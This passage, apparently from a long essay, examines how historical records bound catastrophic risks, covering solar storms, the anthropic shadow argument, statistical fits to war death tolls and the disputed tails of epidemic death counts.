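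Based on long-run frequency alone, the chance of a 1-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth in the next century is one in 5,000. If the undiscovered tenth of these asteroids are as dangerous as the others seemed before their orbits were known, the chance falls to about one in 50,000. Most comets from the outer solar system are still unaccounted for, because they are too distant to see until shortly before they arrive.

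### Solar storms

In a solar storm, charged particles from an eruption on the sun reach Earth and disturb its magnetic field. The Carrington event of 1859 disrupted telegraphs around the world, and a storm of that strength today could damage satellites and power grids. Scientists often measure storms by the Dst index, which tracks how far the magnetic field weakens near the equator, in nanotesla (nT). Dst is negative during a storm, but the values below omit the minus sign. The hourly index starts in 1957, and its largest storm, which blacked out Quebec in March 1989, reached 589 nT. A common estimate for the Carrington event is 850 nT.

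In 2012 Peter Riley estimated a 12% chance of another such storm within a decade, assuming that storm sizes follow a power law. In a 2015 post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, David Roodman tested this assumption on 373 storms from 1957 to 2014. A power law fitted to the storms above 120 nT gave a 17.6% chance per decade. A generalised Pareto curve fitted to the storms above 150 nT gave 0.33%, about a fiftieth as much.

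The two curves differ because they fit the largest storms differently. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Storms up to about 300 nT lie close to such a line, but the larger ones fall below it. Most storms are small, and these small storms largely determine the slope of the power law, which then continues unchanged to 850 nT. The generalised Pareto curve can bend to follow the larger storms, which Roodman found fit an exponential tail better. Suppose that half of all storms above 100 nT exceed 200 nT. If the number halves with each doubling in size, as in a power law, one storm in eight exceeds 800 nT. If it halves with every extra 100 nT, as in an exponential tail, only one in 128 does.

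Roodman thought 0.33% looked a little low, since it implied only a 6.6% chance of a Carrington-sized storm in the two centuries since the industrial revolution, and one had happened. In *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"* (2017), he corrected for the small number of large storms and raised the estimate to 0.70%. The 95% confidence interval widened from 0–4.0% to 0–11.6%, and its upper end almost reached Riley's figure. In tests on simulated data, most of the rival methods produced "95%" intervals that contained the true value only 85% to 90% of the time.

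Older storms suggest that the risk lies towards the top of that interval. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) puts the 1859 storm at about 949 nT and a storm in May 1921 at about 907 nT. The 1872 storm reached at least 834 nT in Bombay, where the observatory lost fourteen minutes of readings while staff brought the instrument back on scale. All three came before the Dst index began. Two storms of roughly Carrington size in the 167 or so years since 1859 imply a chance of about 11% per decade. This count excludes the 1859 storm itself, because starting with a storm known to be very large would bias it. If the true chance were 0.70% per decade, the probability of two or more such storms since 1859 would be under 1%. The count is only a rough check on Roodman's central estimate, because the old measurements come from few stations and the 1921 storm may have been below 850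 nT.

Other estimates fall between the extremes. *New Trends in Astrophysical Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) cites a 2019 calculation of 0.46% to 1.88% per decade. EarthSky reported that Sandra Chapman and colleagues found a chance of 0.7% per year, or about 7% per decade.

Attempts to find a maximum storm size have been less successful. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) fitted a generalised Pareto curve to data from 1957 to 2014 and inferred a ceiling of about 851 nT. This ceiling agrees with some estimates for the 1859 storm, but the newer estimates for the 1859 and 1921 storms exceed it.

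Electric currents in the upper atmosphere also seemed to have a physical limit, because they appeared to stop growing once the solar wind, the stream of particles from the sun, was strong enough. In July 2026 Nithin Sivadas, Maria Walach and colleagues argued in *Nature* that this limit is not real. Lancaster University's *Risks of solar storms may be underestimated warn researchers* attributes it to uncertainty in measurements of the solar wind. Many readings come from spacecraft 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, and the strongest winds there tend to be weaker by the time they reach Earth. According to *Are we underestimating the threat of solar storms?*, a Space.com article, more than a million measurements taken closer to Earth showed the currents still growing as the solar wind strengthened, with no sign of a limit.

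Even a perfect estimate of storm strength would not bound the loss. Elvidge and Themens, in *The Probability of the May 2024 Geomagnetic Superstorm*, calculated that the storm was a one-in-12.5-year event by magnitude but a one-in-41-year event by duration. Either could matter more to a power grid. The sun may behave as it did in 1859, but there was no power grid to damage then. Roodman considers it an open question how much damage a storm twice as strong as that of 1989 would do.

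### Whether survivors can trust their own record

A long record of survival may seem to be no evidence of safety, because no such record can include extinction. In *Anthropic shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that observed frequencies systematically underestimate the rate of catastrophes that destroy their observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that leave no one alive to observe them.

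The main example is a supervolcano that has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, with a 10% chance that humanity survives an eruption. Among a hundred such planets, we would expect fifty to have no eruption in one period, and humanity to survive on five of the other fifty. Only five of the 55 planets that still have people, or one in eleven, would then have an eruption on record. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the frequency that the survivors see.

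Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply their estimates by 5.5. The calculation starts from a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors will probably see, whereas real survivors have to estimate the chance from what they see. They also know they have survived for a long time, which is much more likely if eruptions are rare.

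Suppose the survivors look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. If the chance of an eruption in each period is 50%, the probability of finding exactly one is about 0.5%. If the chance is one in eleven, the probability is about 39%. The survivors had the same 10% chance of living through that eruption in either case, so this factor cancels out. The evidence favours the lower chance by about 72 to one, as it would for a coin that had landed heads once in eleven tosses.

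Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. Unlike humans, the Martian could have found a dead Earth, but both have the same evidence about eruptions and should reach the same estimate. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* comes to a similar conclusion, though its author says they are extremely uncertain.

The remaining disagreement is about how people should reason about their own existence. On some views, someone who started without knowing which person they were would learn something about the total number of people by finding out. Eruptions affect that number, so this could change the estimate. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such a strange starting point, but expects this step to be controversial.

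Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the effect could undermine their limits. They supposed that a species must pass a further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its past. They then recalculated the likelihoods for species that survive long enough to pass it. If the step is a single chance event, the limit weakens from one in 87,000 to, at worst, about one in 53,000, however unlikely the step is. When extinction rates are high, the few species that pass the step do so unusually early and have a short past, so humanity's long past is still evidence of a low rate.

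The limits would fail if every species needed almost 200,000 years to develop science, because all scientists would then find that their species had survived at least that long, however high the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed timetable implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

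Thomas thinks the original limits hold even with a fixed timetable. He argues that the adjusted calculation ignores some of the evidence that extinction is rare, because it assumes humans lived long enough to become observers. When he includes that evidence, the adjustment disappears.

This dispute matters much less for disasters that leave most people alive. If humanity had a 99% chance of surviving each eruption in the example, survivors would see a frequency of 49.7% instead of the true 50%. An epidemic that kills a tenth of the world's population still leaves most people alive to record it, so for losses of that size, missing archives are a much greater problem than a lack of surviving observers.

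### Wide intervals for familiar disasters

Many people witness floods, storms and heatwaves, but even good records of these events support only forecasts with wide ranges. Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, studied 4,055 records of such events in the European Union from 1980 to 2023. The costliest 5% of events accounted for 64% of the total economic loss. They estimated the shape parameter ξ at 0.40 for economic losses and 0.49 for deaths, so both tails are heavy. The 95% interval for deaths ran from 0.17 to 0.91, which corresponds to a tail exponent between about 1.1 and 5.9.

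They then used the predictive method that Padoan had developed with Rizzelli. If a future loss is among the worst 1%, it should fall between €5.2 billion and €36.7 billion with 95% probability. For a disaster among the deadliest 0.1%, the interval is 8,588 to 120,384 deaths. The upper end is about six times the highest daily toll in the data, which was 20,089 deaths in Italy in July 2003.

Intervals that allow only for errors in the fitted curve are narrower than predictive intervals and can mislead. For extreme losses in early June 2024, the narrower interval ran from €7.6 billion to €19.3 billion, and the predictive interval from €3.8 billion to €33 billion. Floods in southern Germany and neighbouring countries that month cost about $5 billion, or roughly €4.6 billion, which falls only within the predictive interval.

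Pacifici and colleagues also found that extreme losses became a smaller share of all recorded losses over the 44 years, although they saw no clear change in the shape of the tail. The share probably fell in part because people reported more of the small and medium-sized losses. An analyst who overlooked this could wrongly conclude that the climate had become safer.

### What makes the good cases good

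The best bounds come from records much longer than the period being forecast. Humanity's 200,000-year history provides two thousand centuries of evidence about the next one. The Dst index covers less than seven decades, which is too short to measure the frequency of geomagnetic storms that may occur once in several centuries.

A long record helps bound future harm only while the mechanism that causes the harm stays the same. Asteroids follow the same physical laws as they did before humans existed, but the harm from a solar storm depends on equipment that people keep replacing. This is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bound to natural risks that have not grown.

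When losses have a heavy tail, physical knowledge of the largest events can make up for the limits of past records, as when astronomers calculate the orbits of large asteroids. The survival bound depends less on such knowledge because it limits only how often extinction occurs, not how bad a lesser catastrophe could be.

Analysts also need a way to find events that the main record missed. For solar storms, old newspapers and magnetic readings cover the years before 1957, and polar ice can preserve traces of particles that nobody measured at the time. *36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints* (2026) found no rise around 1859 in chlorine-36, an isotope that such particles produce in the atmosphere. This result limits how many high-energy particles could have accompanied the Carrington event that year, but not how strongly the storm disturbed Earth's magnetic field.

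## War records and the chance of a war larger than any before

Nobody can observe the next great war in advance, so any bound on its death toll has to rely on the record of past wars and on curves fitted to that record. Asteroids are different because astronomers can find a dangerous one decades before it arrives.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, began the statistical study of wars in the 1940s. He proposed that the death tolls of wars follow a power law and that new wars break out at random at a constant rate. In such a stationary process, wars as large as the two world wars are rare but expected. If Richardson was right, the absence of a third world war since 1945 may owe a lot to luck. Older wars may be a poor guide to the next one if the process has changed.

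### A constant process since 1823

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested Richardson's rules on 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which lists wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The Second World War is the largest, with 16.6 million battle deaths. Estimates that include civilian deaths are several times higher.

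Both rules fitted the data. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths were statistically indistinguishable from a power law with a tail exponent α of about 0.53. (Clauset gives the exponent as 1.53 because he measures how often each exact size occurs, not how often wars exceed it.) With an α of 0.53, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare, and the distribution's mean is infinite.

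Clauset then simulated alternative histories in which each war began on its real date but had a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes. In this model, a century has a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War.

A reader can nearly reproduce that figure by hand. One war in 95 was that deadly, and there are about 52 wars per century, so the chance of at least one such war in a century is 1 − (94/95)^52, or about 42%. This estimate depends on a single event. With one case in 95, a standard 95% interval for the rate is about 0.03% to 5.7% per war, or 1% to 95% per century.

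The 43% is also only an estimate of frequency. A simulation that reuses recorded sizes cannot produce a war larger than the largest on record, so estimates for larger wars require the fitted power law. In the original 2018 version of his study, Clauset used it to estimate a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within 1,339 years, or about 0.05% a year.

Historians often call the period since 1945 the "long peace". To test whether it is unusual, Clauset counted large wars, which he defined as those in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, and five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. But in simulations where the process that generates wars never changed, 62% of the histories contained a 64-year stretch at least as quiet as the later period, and about 11% contained a stretch as violent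 as 1914 to 1939.

Clauset calculated that the quiet pattern would have to continue for about a hundred years after 2003 to become statistically significant. Even a complete absence of large wars would shorten that time by only a few decades.

The process may still have changed moderately, because with so few large wars the test could easily miss such a change. Clauset claims only to have ruled out a dramatic one. He has no explanation for how the process could have stayed constant through two centuries of growth in population, trade and military technology. He raises the possibility that wars became rarer in Europe and, by coincidence, more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia.

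Richardson's constant rate is also open to question. According to *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (2023), the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law too. If so, very long gaps are more common than they would be under a constant rate, and a long peace is even weaker evidence of a change.

### A curve that ends at the world's population

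Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record of 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each of which killed more than 3,000 soldiers and civilians. The record also includes a few mass killings by dictatorships. To compare eras, they scaled every death toll to the world population of 2015, which was 7.2 billion, so a medieval war that killed 1% of humanity counts as 72 million deaths.

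They fitted a generalised Pareto curve to the conflicts above a threshold of 145,000 scaled deaths and estimated a shape parameter ξ of about 1.6, which corresponds to an α of about 0.63. Taken literally, this gives an infinite mean, yet no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with the contradiction by transforming the data before fitting the curve:

φ(*Y*) = *L* − *H* × ln((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*))

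Here *Y* is the number of deaths in a conflict, *L* is the threshold and *H* is the world's population. The transform hardly changes a loss that is small compared with *H*. The 73 million deaths of the Second World War, for example, become 73.4 million. A conflict that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion, and one that killed 99% would go from 7.1 billion to about 33 billion. As *Y* approaches *H*, the transformed loss grows without limit. The transformed losses therefore have no ceiling, and an analyst can fit an ordinary heavy-tailed curve to them. A second formula converts a transformed loss *Z* back into real deaths:

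*Y* = *H* − (*H* − *L*) × e^((*L* − *Z*)/*H*)

Cirillo and Taleb use the term **shadow mean** for the mean of the fitted curve after this conversion. It is finite and accounts for conflicts too large and too rare to have happened yet. For conflicts above the threshold, the shadow mean is 36.9 million scaled deaths, while the average of the recorded conflicts is 17.7 million. With other thresholds, the shadow mean is between 1.85 and 2.9 times the recorded average.

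The shadow mean depends little on the exact ceiling. Raising *H* from 7.2 to 9 billion increases it only to 40.4 million. The assumption that the same curve continues up to the ceiling matters much more. The deadliest conflict in the data, in third-century China, killed about 19% of the people then alive. On the fitted curve, more than half of the shadow mean comes from conflicts that would kill a larger share than that. If armies run out of supplies or of people within reach well before they have killed everyone, the shadow mean is too high.

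Errors in the old records matter less than their size suggests. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million deaths. But when Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, and repeated this 100,000 times, ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the samples. It fell below 1 only when most of the removed conflicts were among the very largest.

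They also looked for a decline in war and found no trend since 1500. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths (unscaled) came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Several decades without such a conflict are therefore almost no evidence that the danger has fallen.

### Evidence that the process changed

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries. In 2016, he and the economist Michael Spagat replied to Cirillo and Taleb. According to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019), they argued that nobody can conclude that war stayed the same after 1945 without directly comparing the periods before and after. They also pointed to several qualitative changes that suggest a more peaceful world. Their statistical objection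 is good, because failing to find a trend in such erratic data is weak evidence that there is none.

Fagan and colleagues looked for changepoints, dates at which the distribution of war sizes shifts, without choosing any dates in advance. Their algorithm divides the wars into consecutive periods and adds a division only if it improves the fit to the data by more than a set penalty. When they tested such methods on simulated power-law data, most detected changes that were not there. They therefore set the penalty in two ways and put most trust in dates that both produced.

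When civil wars were included in the Correlates of War data, both produced a change just before the First World War and another just after the Second. Across two data sets, with and without an adjustment for population, the changes clustered around 1910 and 1950, with others in the 1830s and in 1994. Cirillo and Taleb's transform usually made little difference to the dates, probably because no war in these data killed a large share of humanity.

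The change around 1950 supports Pinker, but these dates depend mainly on small and medium-sized wars, which are by far the most numerous, and may not reflect any change in the very largest wars. The change around 1910 makes it harder to use the record as a limit. If it is real, war became much deadlier within a few years, and a curve fitted in 1900 to nineteenth-century wars would have described a process that was about to end.

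van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, examined 570 wars between and within states from 1816 to 2007. He treated each year from 1859 to 1970 as a possible turning point and estimated the probability that severe wars made up a smaller proportion of all wars after it. For raw battle deaths, the probability averaged over war sizes never rose above 37%. When he divided deaths by world population, it passed 66%, his threshold for a likely decline, in 1940 and peaked in 1947. For most sizes, severe wars after 1946 were about half as common as the earlier record implied.

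Whether war has declined thus depends largely on whether the analyst divides deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this division assumes everyone contributes equally to violence, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Because the world's population has grown so fast, dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars have not changed. Defenders reply that dividing by population approximates what matters to an individual, the risk of dying in a war. Both measures are legitimate, but a fall in the average person's risk does not mean that the largest possible death toll has fallen.

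### Two estimates of an extinction-level war

The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also concluded that war is not declining. He fitted a power law to battle deaths in his book *Only the Dead*. On his curve, a war has a 1 in 200 chance of killing at least twice as many people as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion, roughly everyone alive.

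Stephen Clare, who has studied the risk of war between great powers, used Braumoeller's work to estimate the chance that a war will cause human extinction in the 77 years to 2100. He combined two hypotheses. If the risk of war has not changed, a war begins every two years and each has a 0.06% chance of ending in extinction. If peace has become more durable since 1945, a war begins every five years and each has half that chance. Clare halved the chance using his own judgement rather than a model.

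Clare was 65% confident that peace between the great powers is durable. He had started at 35% but raised it because, at the old rate of two great-power wars a century, there was only a 21% chance of going 77 years without one. His overall estimate was about 1% by 2100 (more exactly 0.95%, or 0.0124% a year).

Vasco Grilo, who writes about global catastrophic risks, suspected that the power law exaggerated the danger. Roodman's estimate for a giant solar storm had fallen steeply when he replaced a power law with a generalised Pareto curve, and Grilo expected the estimate for war to fall by many powers of ten. He calculated battle deaths as a share of world population for each year from 1816 to 2014 and kept the worst tenth of the years. He then fitted 111 types of curve to the logarithms of these shares.

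Grilo assumed that soldiers make up half of all war deaths and used each curve to calculate the chance that war would kill everyone in a single year. He preferred the median result from the 100 best-fitting curves, which was 6.36 × 10^−14 a year, or about one in 16 trillion. Clare's figure is about two billion times as high.

Nearly all of this gap comes from the choice of curve. When Grilo fitted a Pareto curve (a pure power law) to his own data, he got an extinction risk of 0.0122% a year, almost the same as Clare's. The generalised Pareto curve gave exactly zero because its shape parameter was negative, which gave the curve a maximum below extinction.

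Both curves fit the data closely, and so did many others. Grilo measured fit by R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. R² was at least 99.7% for 102 of the curves, but the extinction risks he reported for them ranged from zero to 15.7% a year. The top figure cannot be right, because he multiplied every result by the 10% chance that a year falls in the tail, so no result can exceed 10%. In a later comment he gave a maximum of 2.95% for his preferred share of soldiers. That is not believable either, since at that rate humanity would have had only about a one in 400 chance of surviving the 199 years in the data.

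The disagreement begins close to the edge of the record. Grilo's estimates for less extreme years were:

| Share of humanity killed by war in one year | Best-fitting curve | Median of the 10 best | Median of the 100 best |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 20 |
| At least 1% | 1 in 130 trillion | 0 | 1 in 2,000 |
| At least 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 in 29 million |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 in 16 trillion |

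War has killed 0.1% of humanity in several recorded years, and estimates of the chance of such a year agree. The worst year on record reached 0.3%, by Grilo's assumptions. For a year at 1%, little more than three times as bad, curves that fit the record equally well give chances ranging from one in 2,000 to zero. A bound from a fitted tail should be trusted only for losses at which such curves still agree, and an extrapolation to extinction has to go about 330 times beyond the worst year.

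### Combining curves that disagree

Grilo's estimate depends heavily on the choice of the median. The mean of the same 100 curves is 0.132% a year, about ten times Clare's estimate. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the analysis, argued that something close to the mean is correct. If ten models of the tail seem equally plausible and the data cannot separate them, each has a one in ten chance of being right, and the overall risk is the average of their estimates. That average will rightly depend most on the models that give the highest risk.

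Grilo replied that one bad model can distort a mean. The mean of his 33 best curves was around 10^−13 a year, but adding the 34th, which gave 0.0219%, raised it to about 6 × 10^−6. He thought such an outlier should count for little or nothing. He noted that on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast has been more accurate than the mean.

That evidence concerns forecasters on Metaculus, who have overlapping information and whose individual errors a median removes. Grilo's curves are rival hypotheses, at most one of which can be true, so the evidence doesn't apply to them. The formula of Ord and colleagues does, and it weights each answer by the probability that its model is correct.

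A simple mean is also a poor choice, because it gives full weight to curves under which humanity would probably have died out long ago. But using the median requires far more confidence than twenty years of data can justify. For the total risk to stay near 6.36 × 10^−14, the probability that the power law holds as far as extinction would have to be below one in two billion. If that probability were 1%, the risk would be about one in 800,000 a year, which is a hundredth of Clare's figure but still millions of times Grilo's.

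A power law for war deaths must fail somewhere, because deaths cannot exceed the population. Grilo gave this as a further reason to distrust the power law, but it does not show that the law fails at death tolls low enough to matter. Cirillo and Taleb's curve has the same limit, and it still gives a conflict above their threshold about a one in 900 chance of killing at least 90% of humanity.

Some evidence for an earlier bend comes from how wars are fought. The political scientists Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky suggested in 2004 that very large wars are harder to sustain because public pressure to end them grows and the diplomacy and logistics become unmanageable. Clare himself found it hard to imagine how the Second World War could have gone on until it killed every farmer in Australia.

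Grilo made the disagreement easier to judge by asking how likely extinction is once a war has killed 10% of humanity in a year. Any of his curves that gave an annual extinction risk as high as 0.0122% also put this chance at 14.8% or more, which he considered far too high. Clare agreed that it seemed high, though perhaps not ludicrously so, and thought his own estimate might be about ten times too large. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe which killed 10% of humanity would go on to kill 95%, and a 10% chance for a biological one. Neither figure measures extinction, but people can discuss such probabilities using what they know about food supplies and remote islands, which they cannot do for the shape parameter of a curve.

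### Years, logarithms and goodness of fit

Most researchers count deaths per war, and Clare was uneasy about Grilo's use of deaths per year. Grilo chose deaths per year because births replace some of the dead. A war that killed 8 billion people over a century would not end humanity if children kept being born. Even during the Second World War, the world's population grew by almost 5%.

Clare objected that the years of one war are not independent. The objection is serious because only about twenty years were in the worst tenth, and twelve of them belonged to the two world wars. The tail was therefore fitted to far fewer than twenty separate events. Counting years instead of wars makes the data look more informative than they are, but it does not explain the gap with Clare's estimate, since the power law gave nearly the same risk either way.

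Extreme value theory gives no special support to the fit that produced zero, although Grilo cited it in favour of the generalised Pareto curve. The theorem behind that curve concerns the losses themselves, but he fitted the curve to their logarithms. If losses follow a generalised Pareto curve, their logarithms generally follow a different one, which his software did not offer. Grilo acknowledged this in a note. Even where the theorem applies, twenty independent observations would leave a standard error of about 0.22 on a shape parameter near zero, which is seldom small enough to show that the parameter is negative.

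Clauset, whom Grilo consulted, had broader objections. A high R² does not show a good fit for heavy-tailed data. The few largest events fluctuate so much that a graph of a true power law often appears to bend downwards at the end, so a bend is weak evidence of a thinner tail. The theorem holds only in the limit of very large samples, and nobody can tell how close the war data are to that limit. Clauset recommended first rejecting the curves that fail a proper statistical test, then combining the rest while allowing for errors in their parameters. But he did not expect even good methods to be accurate so far beyond the data, and he regarded such calculations as thought experiments rather than science.

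Grilo's next analysis, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), supports these objections. Grilo applied the same software to deaths of soldiers and civilians in conflicts from 1400 to 2000. This time the Pareto curve gave an extinction risk of zero and the generalised Pareto curve gave 0.035% a year, reversing the order of the earlier estimates. The generalised Pareto curve had the higher R², but Grilo judged from the graph that it fitted much worse, and he accepted that R² was not a reliable guide.

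The new data also needed a large correction for missing conflicts. Peter Brecke, who compiled them, guessed that the catalogue covers 3% to 5% of the true deaths in 1400, perhaps 20% or 25% by the end of the eighteenth century, and 90% in 1900. He warned that these figures were hardly better than a wild guess. The correction moved the worst years from the world wars to the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War.

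Because the 111 curves gave such different estimates, Grilo then fitted simple power laws to smaller and smaller parts of the tail. A fit to the worst 48% of years gave a risk close to Clare's. A fit to the years in which conflict killed more than about 0.1% of humanity gave roughly 0.001% a year, and a fit to the worst 32 years gave 9 × 10^−12. He preferred the last figure because he thought the most extreme years should be the best guide to extinction and that 32 points were enough.

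Many of those 32 years probably belong to the Thirty Years' War, which lasted nearly that long. If so, the steep drop at the end of the tail partly reflects the size of one war. The estimate also changed by a factor of about ten million when Grilo used a different portion of the record. An analyst who used only one of those portions would have reported a precise number, with no sign of how much it depended on that choice.

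### Old wars and new weapons

Clare's other main objection was that wars, even if independent of one another, did not all come from the same distribution. The Second World War was so deadly partly because of machine guns, bombers and a connected world economy, and about a third of the data came from before 1900, when a war across several continents was much harder to fight. Cirillo and Taleb, who found no trend in the record, similarly argue that a war in ancient Italy could not have harmed anyone in Australia, but a war today could spread everywhere.

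Grilo replied that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, yet war deaths as a share of population show no clear upward trend. If anything, he found a slight decline, although he was unsure it would remain under a different correction for missing conflicts. He suggested that people's ability to prevent harm tends to grow along with their ability to cause it.

The flat trend is reasonable evidence against the idea that better weapons automatically make wars deadlier in proportion. It is much weaker evidence about the largest possible war. A weapon can raise the upper limit on deaths for decades without affecting the annual count, which includes only deaths that have occurred, and nuclear arsenals have done this since 1945. Grilo accepted that nuclear weapons might be a reason to depart from the historical figure, but he thought the risk from them was also very small.

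Clare found it hard to accept a prior of one in 16 trillion while nuclear powers were confronting each other and military technology was advancing, since no realistic evidence could raise such a number to a level worth worrying about. Another participant argued that the same method, applied to deaths from asteroids over the past two centuries, would make an impact that killed a billion people seem almost impossible, whatever astronomers knew about asteroids. Grilo answered that the asteroid record would require an extrapolation of at least seven powers of ten, compared with two and a half for war, and that astronomers' own models also put the risk of extinction very low. The extrapolation for war is shorter, but it still goes far beyond the point at which his curves began to disagree.

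Grilo called 6.36 × 10^−14 a prior, a starting point to adjust for weapons and for indirect effects such as the collapse of civilisation. He said that it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He still thought that only extraordinary evidence could justify a high estimate of the risk of extinction from a war, including one fought with AI.

He drew a different conclusion about AI outside war. One reader asked whether the same method would show that AI cannot cause extinction, given how few people cars and factory machines have killed. Grilo said it would be a mistake to put advanced AI in the same class as cars. He thought the history of species driven extinct by new competitors was a better comparison, and he agreed that an annual extinction risk as low as 6.36 × 10^−14 would not make sense for AI.

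## Epidemic records and the precedents that failed in 2020

As with wars, most epidemics are small and a few cause most of the deaths. Covid-19 also provided a recent test of planning by precedent, which the war record lacks. A pandemic of its size was not exceptional when compared with several centuries of epidemics. But British officials had based their plans for a new coronavirus on two recent outbreaks, and their worst case was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

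### Seventy-two epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death of the fourteenth century killed about 137.5 million people, or 39% of the deaths from all 72 epidemics.

Cirillo and Taleb drew a maximum-to-sum plot to judge how heavy the tail is. The plot shows the largest loss so far divided by the sum of losses so far, recalculated after each loss. If the distribution has a finite mean, this ratio shrinks towards zero as losses accumulate, because the sum grows faster than the largest loss. For the heights of 72 adults, it would end below 2%. For the epidemics, it was 88% after the plague of Justinian in the sixth century, 65% after the Black Death, and still 39% after sixty-one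 more epidemics. They took this as a sign that the mean would be infinite if the world's population did not limit the deaths.

Cirillo and Taleb then fitted a generalised Pareto curve to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. The tail exponent α was about 0.62, almost the same as their figure for wars. With so few epidemics, the 95% range for α runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the mean could be finite. They acknowledge this but give more weight to the plots.

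### A rival curve

Corral (2020) reanalysed the same data in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*. A power law with α = 0.344 fitted the 43 epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths. A log-normal curve fitted all 72, and the two curves were very close across the recorded range. They differ in theory because only the log-normal has a finite mean.

Corral simulated sets of 72 losses from the log-normal, which has a finite mean, and drew the same plot for each. The ratio did not approach zero in these samples either. The plot shows that a few epidemics dominate the record, but 72 losses are therefore too few to show that the mean is infinite.

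The estimated exponent also depended on where Corral started the tail. It rose from 0.34 with a threshold of 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at 360,000, and to more than 1 at the highest thresholds. A steady rise like this is expected from a log-normal distribution but not from a true power law. The log-normal did not fit the 21 largest epidemics significantly better than the power law, but simulated log-normal data gave the same result, so this test cannot show which distribution is correct.

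To see what the dispute means in practice, suppose that an epidemic has already killed a million people. The fitted curves give these chances for its final toll:

| Curve | More than 10 million | More than the Black Death | More than 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corral's power law (α = 0.344) | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Cirillo and Taleb's curve (α of about 0.62) | 30% | 6% | 1.7% |
| Corral's log-normal | 33% | 6% | 1.2% |

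Of the 18 epidemics on the list that killed at least a million people, six killed at least 10 million, so all three curves are reasonable in that range. There are no data above the Black Death's toll, and the curves' estimates diverge. Up to a billion deaths, the choice of exponent matters more than the choice between a power law and a log-normal. Cirillo and Taleb's curve is much closer to the log-normal than to Corral's power law.

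Corral calculated the average final toll of an epidemic that has passed a million deaths. The 18 recorded cases average 21 million, but even the log-normal gives more than 100 million, and a power law with α below 1 gives an infinite average. Corral thought the log-normal figure was exaggerated. More than half of it comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist.

Even with deaths capped at the world's population, the estimated average toll depends on how the curve approaches that cap. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, tried several ways of ending a power law with α = 0.62, and the average toll of epidemics above 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million. A record of 72 epidemics is unlikely to show which curve is right, because most of the curves are nearly identical up to about a billion deaths and the record has only about a 1% chance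 of including an epidemic that large.

Corral also objected to the transform that Cirillo and Taleb use for both epidemics and wars. It moves all the probability of tolls larger than the whole population to tolls just below it, which raises the estimated probability of near-total extinction for no physical reason. He concluded that analysts should stop calculating such averages. His criticism is much weaker against estimates for tolls of around 10 million, which several epidemics have reached.

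### Comparing deaths across centuries

The list has large gaps. After the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735, its only entry before 1485 is the Black Death, whereas 11 entries date from 2008 or later. Corral found that it omits ten epidemics in Spain alone that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by randomly removing up to seven epidemics at a time, and α stayed below 1. Corral replied that random removals cannot correct for the smaller and older epidemics already missing from the record.

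Even a complete list of past epidemics would combine different pathogens, populations and kinds of medicine. Medieval plague travelled at the speed of ships and carts. In 2003 one person with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) infected ten people in a Hong Kong hotel, and six of them then flew to five countries. But modern hospitals and public health agencies can stop outbreaks that medieval towns could not. Faster travel raises the chance of a very large death toll and better medicine lowers it, and a single death toll does not show how much each contributed.

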